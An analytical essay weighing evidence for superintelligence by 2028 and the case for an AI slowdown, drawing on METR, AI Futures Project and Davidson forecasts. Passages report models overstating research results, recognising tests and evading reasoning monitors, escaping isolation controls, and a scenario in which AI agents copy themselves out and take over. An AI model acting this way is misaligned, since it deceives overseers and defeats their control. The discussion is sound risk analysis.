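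Two days later METR used the record to estimate a rate of change. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

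Seven is much larger than two, but it is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break coincides with events that were already public knowledge. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ideas, and used computing power that it had been unable to use before. Gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It is a good objection, and it resembles the worry about Anthropic's baseline, because in both cases a slow period just before the break makes the break look sharper.

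The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of what OpenAI's models can do stayed on trend when the loss broke from its own. On 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so an improvement in one measure might not show up in the others. Until someone tests this, the sevenfold figure describes one stage of training at one company and isn't directly comparable to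 METR's twofold figure.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has its own definition of a worrying speedup. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the dangers that it will watch for as its models improve and how it will respond. In the version that took effect in July 2026, one of the thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

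1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements moved closer to this threshold during the autumn. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a less definite private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for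 its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR was more cautious in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also thought the public risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

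Parts of the policy's wording favour Cotra's reading. Anthropic need only expect the rate of progress to double, and AI need only be a plausible cause, so METR's uncertainty about the 80% hardly matters. But the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic. Against a faster baseline, the same progress could be less than a doubling. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. Cotra may well be right, but METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3, so it can't show that Anthropic has passed the policy's threshold of 2.

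## From a measured speedup to a date for superintelligence

METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026. Jurkovic needs a forecast for the next two years, which a doubled pace alone doesn't provide. If superintelligence was ten years away at the old pace, a constant doubled pace would make it five. For it to arrive in less than two years, the speedup would have to keep growing, and the resulting AI would have to become good at much more than AI research.

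### Greenblatt's comparison with AI 2027

Jurkovic relies on a shortcut that Ryan Greenblatt posted on X. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, dates its events and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Greenblatt estimated that the scenario's fictional AI company moves as fast as Anthropic does now in around March 2027. Jurkovic infers that real progress in AI research is ahead of a scenario he already considered extremely bullish.

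Lifland and colleagues made the same comparison and put the real world five months ahead. They counted only the part of the speedup that METR attributes to AI, which they estimate at 1.7 times. Because speedups multiply, one natural way to give AI 80% of a doubling is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1.74. Simple proportion gives 1.8. METR's uncertainty about the size of the speedup matters much more than the choice between these formulas. With the first formula, an overall speedup of 1.3 leaves 1.2 for AI, and a speedup of 3 leaves 2.4.

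In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about nine months after March 2027. Nine months after METR's measurement is the summer of 2027, well before Jurkovic's median of early 2028, so his date already allows for some delay. If the remaining events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, as measurable progress did in 2025, the nine months would become 14 and superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2027. It would arrive after Jurkovic's outer limit of November 2028 only if those events moved at less than 40% of the scenario's pace.

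That margin only helps if the scenario is right about what follows a speedup of 1.7, and events so far have not followed it closely. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario earlier in 2026, it estimated that AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The estimated speedup has gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it in under a year, so the speedup is either changing very fast or hard to measure.

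AI also still falls far short of the scenario in the length of task it can do alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. He looked at the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The scenario's figure was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam also estimated from benchmark scores that METR's test would show 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

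Both comparisons can be correct. Researchers who hand AI hundreds of short jobs a day could work much faster even if AI can't do a long job alone. But in *AI 2027* the later acceleration comes from agents that run the research themselves, and a company whose agents are reliable for 12 minutes is not close to that. So matching the scenario's speedup is weak evidence that its next nine months will follow.

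Naam considers several replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks in the data may be impossible. He could not test the first because Anthropic has not published comparable data. His 80% standard also makes the results look worse than a lower one would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

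### What compounding does to the date

Without the scenario, a forecaster has to decide whether the speedup will keep growing. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how many months' worth of progress at the old pace would happen in the 14 months up to early 2028 and in Jurkovic's limit of two years.

| Pace from November 2026 | Old-pace progress in 14 months | Old-pace progress in 24 months |
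|---|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | 14 months | 24 months |
| Constant at 2 times | 28 months | 48 months |
| Starts at 2 times, doubles every 12 months | 43 months | 104 months |
| Starts at 2 times, doubles every 6 months | 70 months | 260 months |
| Starts at 2 times, doubles every 6 months, stops at 4 times | 49 months | 89 months |

Nobody knows how many years of progress at the old pace separate current AI from superintelligence, but the answer matters less if the speedup compounds. If the distance is ten years, a constant pace of twice the old one covers it in five. A pace that starts at double and then doubles every year takes about 26 months, and one that doubles every six months takes about 18. People who disagree by several years about the distance can end up only months apart on the date, provided they agree that the speedup compounds.

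The change in Jurkovic's own forecast fits this arithmetic. In February he expected AGI at the end of 2029, about 38 months after METR's measurement. If progress ran at a constant double speed, those 38 months would shrink to 19, which gives the middle of 2028. If the pace started at double and then doubled every year, they would shrink to about 13, which is close to the date he gave on 17 November. The calculation overstates the shortening, though, if his February forecast already allowed for some acceleration, as it presumably did.

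The speedup's growth rate is much less certain than its current size. Lifland and colleagues fitted some of their forecasts to an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If the whole pace keeps growing by the same factor every six months, it doubles about once a year and reaches roughly 4 times the old pace by January 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates AI's help to programmers differently, first subtracting 1 because a speedup of 1 means no help. By that method, the extra speed has grown from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling in a little over three months, and the pace would reach about 14 times the old one by January 2028. Both curves fit the same two data points, so the data can't show which is right.

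Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate of the average pace over about a year can't establish that it will compound.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones relevant to Jurkovic's date. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what Jurkovic calls superintelligence.

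In August the group wrote that its timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change and supported the new dates with several methods.

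| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that researchers report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
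| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The method that uses it assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, and still gives 2027. So a forecaster can expect SAR next year without believing in runaway growth, as long as the recent pace is real and research taste keeps up with it.

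The last method in the table uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress many times, each time with different assumptions about quantities such as AI's research taste. In November the forecasters discarded every simulation that did not match the speedup implied by METR's report. Half of the rest reached SAR by February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May moved the dates later, because it removed many of the simulations in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

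This procedure assumes that the model is sound and that the real world resembles one of its unusual simulations. A model that gave such a low probability to a speedup this large in August may have a flaw that also makes its later dates unreliable. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's understanding that AI still needed human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training. The group did not adopt February as its overall forecast.

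The six methods also share sources: Anthropic's automation graph, researchers' reports of their own speed, and METR's assessment of Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement among six independent estimates would be.

Still, the group had a good reason to change its mind a lot after one report. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR then estimated a large speedup before full automation. If that estimate is right, a main reason for the later dates no longer holds.

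### Davidson's feedback loop

Even if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, progress might not accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson treats these as separate questions. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. His second judgement depends on a loop with three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour, allowing for its quality as well as its quantity.
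2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate when computing power stays fixed. Even if AI does all the research, progress could speed up or slow down. If three equal improvements in capability take six months, then five, then four, progress is accelerating, and if that continues it becomes an intelligence explosion. If they take six, seven and then eight months, progress is slowing down, because ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them.

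He finds the new evidence most informative about the first stage. Over the past year, capabilities advanced about as much as they would have in two years at the old pace, and research labour rose by much more than he would have expected from that advance. He raised his estimate of the third stage a little, because some recent progress seems to have come from improvements that were easier to find. He raised his estimate of the second stage only slightly.

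The loop could still hold even if AI supplied little labour. If progress doubled without much extra labour, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected, which strengthens the third stage instead. Davidson allows one exception, where hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster than before.

Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way", and says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be. The project nevertheless used a model of his to support its forecast. That model gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, but Davidson is unsure whether it can. He wrote in the first version of his argument, posted on 12 November, that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration. Two years at that pace would bring four to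 six years of progress at the old pace, which would reach superintelligence by Jurkovic's outer limit only if the remaining distance is fairly short.

### Computing power as a limit

AI can't create more computing power for experiments just by writing better code. Davidson at first thought the speedup at Anthropic had ruled out the strong versions of this objection that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, on 18 November, he wrote only that the speedup counted against the most extreme version, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too.

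He still considers a cap at several times today's pace plausible, and the last row of the illustration shows the effect it could have. If the pace stops growing at 4 times the old one, two years contain 89 months of old-pace progress instead of 260, which is still more than seven years' worth. A cap at this level would rule out the most explosive forecasts without making Jurkovic's two years implausible.

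Some training methods may also work only at a larger scale, so even a very clever AI researcher might be unable to discover or benefit from them until it had more computing power. Davidson takes this possibility seriously. METR's tentative finding of no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months is only weak evidence against it. The objection is also weaker over two years than over ten, since companies are still increasing their computing power.

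Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, raises a different problem with computing power. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its computing power for experiments, because a company should give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculates that if computing power for experiments grew at twice the usual rate, overall progress would speed up by 1.24 times without any extra help from AI.

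Tadepalli expects this cause to be about as important as AI's help, but his own figure supports a smaller role. Dividing the measured 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 to explain, whereas equal shares would be about 1.4 each. Even so, an AI-driven speedup of 1.5 would be noticeably lower than the 1.7 in the November forecasts. The split would also matter for the future, because Anthropic can't keep increasing its computing power as easily as it can run better software.

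### Evidence of a smaller effect from AI

Tadepalli also doubts that AI could be making researchers as fast as the calculations require. In his explainer, he had attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to a sevenfold increase in each researcher's speed. By his calculation, an increase that large would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. He gets the 98% figure by treating one researcher at seven times normal speed as equivalent to about 49 ordinary ones, because adding people to a project gives diminishing returns. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

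OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

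The survey is a useful check because researchers may think harder about what they would give up than about a productivity multiple. Tadepalli doubts that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would also say the equivalent, that it makes them 1,100% more productive. The survey lowers the plausible estimate of AI's contribution, but it can't give a total for Anthropic because it covers a different company and its comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever help that model already gave.

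He also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Six months earlier, its models had looked far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many people expected the leaders' better internal AI to keep them ahead. Google's new Gemini models have since done very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. Tadepalli accepts that a gap probably remains between the companies' unreleased models, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

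Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent.

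These results don't contradict METR's estimate, because in October the speedup at Anthropic came mainly from people working with AI, and people can choose the ideas and let AI run the experiments. The test is relevant to the next step, when AI chooses the ideas too. One task and two models are limited evidence, and models are improving quickly. But an AI that finds 15% of a known improvement and then exaggerates its result is some way from replacing the best human researchers, and that gap would have to close within about a year for the 2027 forecasts to be right.

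### Noise in short trends

METR's estimate covers only about a year of progress and depends heavily on the choice of analysis. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the main weaknesses of METR's assessment but still considers its central finding significant. That seems fair for a claim about the present, but a forecast magnifies the uncertainty because, as Mowshowitz writes, small changes in how fast something accelerates can dramatically change when it happens.

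Better data may not arrive soon, because the models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

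Noise can hide fast progress as well as exaggerate it. In January, Cotra forecast that AI would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. Todd found that nearly all the forecasts he scored in October were also too conservative. The uncertainty therefore justifies a wider range of dates in both directions, but it is a poor reason to return to the old forecast.

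Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised people as much as it did. He noted in his first post on it that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He made only minor changes to his forecast. If he is right, some of the sudden movement in November came from people catching up with older evidence.

### From AI research to every other field

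A date for SAR implies a date for superintelligence only if an AI that excels at AI research soon excels at nearly everything else. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly, because a company could use its automated researchers to build more generally capable AI. Jurkovic appears to agree, since he puts AGI and superintelligence only a few months apart.

Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. AI researchers get quick feedback because they can run an experiment and measure the result. Other fields may need data that is slow or expensive to collect, such as the outcomes of medical treatments, or involve work whose quality is hard to judge. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its assessment gives no reason to change their mind to someone who expected a barrier in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has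 not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

An automated researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, and then the barrier would fall quickly, or it might find that some knowledge comes only from months of trials in the outside world. The AI Futures Project treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as another stage of AI research, and Jurkovic's early 2028 date depends on a similar assumption. METR's report does not support this part of the forecast.

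### Where forecasters now put the date

Forecasters disagree less about 2027 than their headlines suggest. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", while the AI Futures Project considers it likely. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

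| Forecaster | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |
| Jurkovic | Median for superintelligence perhaps early 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%; surprising if nothing close to it exists by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, as Mowshowitz reports | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely |

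Greenblatt, whose comparison Jurkovic uses, was once further from the early end of this range. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he argued that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. His change of mind suggests that METR's evidence persuaded people who had doubted the earliest dates.

Tadepalli's title denies only that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, which is compatible with Jurkovic's outer limit of November 2028 and even with his median. The evidence makes that outer limit plausible, but calling METR's report alone "substantial evidence" that superintelligence is less than two years away goes too far. The report bears directly on how fast AI research is moving. The forecast also depends on whether the speedup compounds, for which the report offers some evidence, and on how well AI's research skill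 carries over to other fields, for which it offers none.

Mowshowitz concludes from the spread of dates that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

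## Why the essay wants a slowdown within 6 to 12 months

The essay forecasts superintelligence in early 2028, but its deadline for a slowdown comes from its second premise, which Jurkovic presents as a consequence of the short timelines. This premise concerns futures where an intelligence explosion happens and the leading company fails to solve alignment before it ends. Jurkovic thinks that in "a substantial share" of these futures, people can avoid a catastrophe only by pacing AI aggressively or pausing it within 6 to 12 months.

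The size of that share depends mostly on when the explosion comes. If it comes in 2030, people could slow AI down in 2028 or 2029 and still be in time. But under Jurkovic's median, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 in about half of the futures where nobody slows AI down. In those futures, a slowdown that began after November 2027 would have a few months at most to work. The share could be more than half, because a company with less time is more likely to fail at alignment. It would be smaller if a last-minute slowdown could still succeed, or if misaligned superintelligence didn't always lead to catastrophe.

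Mowshowitz's dates are somewhat later, so he would presumably put the share lower. He calls it realistic but unlikely that in 2027 humanity will pass the "point of no return," after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The deadline could be worth planning around even if it matters in only a modest share of futures. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the leading company goes through an intelligence explosion without solving alignment, and that 40% of those cases require a slowdown by November 2027. The deadline would then matter in 20% of all futures, so Jurkovic can defend it without thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

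He also claims only that a slowdown is necessary in these cases. It might not be enough, and someone could accept the deadline but doubt that any achievable slowdown would be long enough to prevent the catastrophe.

### Why the slowdown has to come before automation

Jurkovic expects AI to automate much of AI research during 2027. As long as people direct the research, a company can slow down by deciding to. Once AI systems choose most of the ideas, run most of the experiments and check most of the results, the staff may not understand what they would be stopping or be able to tell whether it has stopped. A slowdown therefore has to begin while people still reliably direct the systems doing the research.

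The 6-to-12-month window ends in mid-November 2027, late in the year when Jurkovic expects AI to take over most of the research. If that happens by the summer, a slowdown that begins in November will be too late.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives further reasons for acting early in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be "very costly and painful". AI companies have weak security, so if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. He also doubts that companies and governments assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

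Stopping also puts a company further behind as AI progress speeds up. At today's pace, which is double the old one, a company that stops for three months falls behind a competitor that continues by six months of progress at the old pace. If AI were advancing at four times the old pace, the same stop would put it a year behind by that measure.

A slowdown also takes time to arrange. In mid-2026, Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future of the technology, argued in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* that nobody can stop AI development at the moment they decide it is necessary, and that the danger would keep growing while they tried. One commenter expected a pause to need public support, technical proposals and several rounds of international talks, after which governments would probably agree to a pause starting two years later. On that schedule, an international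 pause within 12 months is impossible. This may be why Jurkovic puts companies and California ahead of Washington and doesn't mention a treaty in his summary.

Another commenter thought the US government could get about 80% of the way by ordering the big American companies to stop and settling the details later, and cited its recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that it can move fast. But a government can restrict a model's release without affecting the company's internal research, which is what Jurkovic's deadline concerns. In a reply, someone called a pause on release alone "in many ways worse than useless".

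### Christiano's warnings

Christiano's interview with Patel appeared three days after Jurkovic's essay. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview as a private citizen.

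He gave several probabilities that month, and they cover different events and periods.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Development doesn't slow |
| AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
| AI takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
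| AI takeover within three years | "High risk" | None reported |

Christiano gave the last estimate at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, as Forbes Australia reported. He gave the others in the interview, where he called the risk of takeover "pretty severe" even over the next 6 to 12 months, though he didn't predict that one would happen in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

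Christiano also described how a takeover might happen, according to *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026). In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents that a company uses internally gains effective control of the company, and the agents copy themselves outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. A company could lose control in this way without ever releasing the model.

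These estimates fit Jurkovic's forecast quite well, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 is compatible with a 50% chance by early 2028. Jurkovic has in mind the kind of case where superintelligence arrives that soon and nobody slows down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano's figures imply that more than 30% of such cases would lead to a takeover, because "significantly more than 10%" is more than 30% of one in three.

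However, Jurkovic treats the 6 to 12 months as the time left to start slowing down, while Christiano thinks AI could take over within that period. If Christiano is right, Jurkovic's deadline may be too late.

Some people inside the companies had similar fears before METR's report came out. *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon thought things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but said competition made it hard for any company to hold back without wider coordination.

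The economics blogger Nicholas Decker disagrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, published three days before METR's report, Decker (2026) wrote that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence his views. He still worries that an AI could evade the AIs monitoring it long enough to use biological weapons or convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. If he is right about the three years, pausing within 12 months would be premature.

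### Whether companies could align the first automated researchers

OpenAI's own tests give mixed evidence. In November 2026 the company announced that its new GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But according to its system card, which describes what a model can do and how the company tested it, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings weaken the good results, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than at work.

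Axios reported the same month that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Keeping such a model in-house would not address Jurkovic's concern, because automated researchers would do their work inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

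Incidents have also happened outside tests. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, writes that several leading companies have reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacking outside computer systems. Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, is asking AI developers to stop, so he has a reason to pick the worst cases, but the companies reported these incidents themselves.

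Even so, current AI systems do what people want most of the time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how much people can infer from this behaviour about future systems, which would vastly outnumber people and be smarter than them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think they couldn't.

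A company might keep its first automated researchers under control and still lose control of the superintelligent systems they build. It could watch the researchers closely, limit what they can access and reject work it doesn't trust. Christiano thinks better grading and fixing "reward hacks", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

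Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will lead to everyone's death at about 50%. No measurement can confirm this estimate, but it shows that an experienced safety researcher can think failure about as likely as success.

### Whether AI could solve alignment during the explosion

AI might help the leading company solve alignment in time. If millions of AI agents can speed up research on AI capabilities, they could also speed up research on AI safety. Häggström says the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is the hope that AI will find the solution. He reports that Christiano expects things to end badly unless AI comes up with something clever that people haven't yet thought of.

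Capabilities and alignment research may not speed up equally. A company can test whether a new training method works by training a model and measuring the result, but it has no comparable test of whether a superintelligent system will remain loyal once it could get away with disobedience. METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace on tasks that a program or language model can grade, and much of capabilities research fits that description better than the hardest parts of alignment do.

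AIs that do research also have to report their findings honestly. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, both overstated their results. People could catch the exaggeration by testing the methods. If an AI exaggerated the evidence that its successor was safe, the company using it might not find out until the successor was running the research. An AI with its own goals would also have a reason to mislead, so it is risky to rely on AI for research into whether AI can be trusted.

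If a year's progress happens in three months, people also have only three months to review the safety research that accompanied it. They can have other AI systems review it, but then they have to trust those systems too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project writes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which it calls nebulous. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

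A solution is still possible. Several methods that each have less than even odds of working could have better odds combined, especially if they fail for different reasons. But the evidence supports Jurkovic in treating failure as likely enough to plan for.

### What people would do with the extra time

Joshua Achiam, an AI researcher, objects to calls for delay by asking what people would use the time for. If researchers don't know how to align superintelligence, or which experiments would help them find out, they could wait six months and then face the same risk. A pause is effective only if people have work they can finish, or at least substantially advance, while it lasts.

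Security is the clearest candidate. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. That gives the pause a purpose and an end condition. It would also make a later slowdown easier, because a company with good security could hold back a dangerous model with less worry about theft. But the work may take longer than six months. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote three years earlier that the security needed for dangerous models would not be "a quick fix" (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're Not Ready*). Christiano's complaint suggests that the companies still haven't done enough.

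A slowdown could also give rules and research time to catch up. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, wants more time for regulation and for developing AI that is "safe-by-design", meaning that safety is built in from the start. New rules could take shape within a year, but a new kind of AI would probably take longer.

The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. It would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, it would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

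On this view, a few months would be valuable mainly as the start of something longer. Achiam's question is therefore hardest to answer for someone who wants a short pause and expects to solve alignment during it. Jurkovic partly answers it by recommending measurements and embedded assessments, which could show whether the pause should continue. He doesn't say in his summary how long a pause should last or what should end it. Several commenters on Grace's post wanted conditions of this kind, and one doubted that a pause had any chance of being adopted without them.

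### Lost benefits and the fear of a permanent stop

A pause would delay any good that superintelligence might do, such as curing diseases, but the harm from a short delay is easy to overstate. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Even if superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Christiano's estimates of the risk are many times larger than that. But a delay that accomplished nothing wouldn't lower the risk at all, so the calculation doesn't resolve Achiam's objection.

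Ralston also thinks people could have many of the benefits without superintelligence. He suggests developing specialized models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and those used in self-driving cars, and making better use of existing AI. He accepts that stopping might cause short-term economic pain.

The case for a pause is weaker if the pause becomes permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, recent AI progress depends on huge and growing investment, and investors scare easily. If a pause interrupted that investment, it would be hard to restart, and progress would depend on the slow improvement of computer chips.

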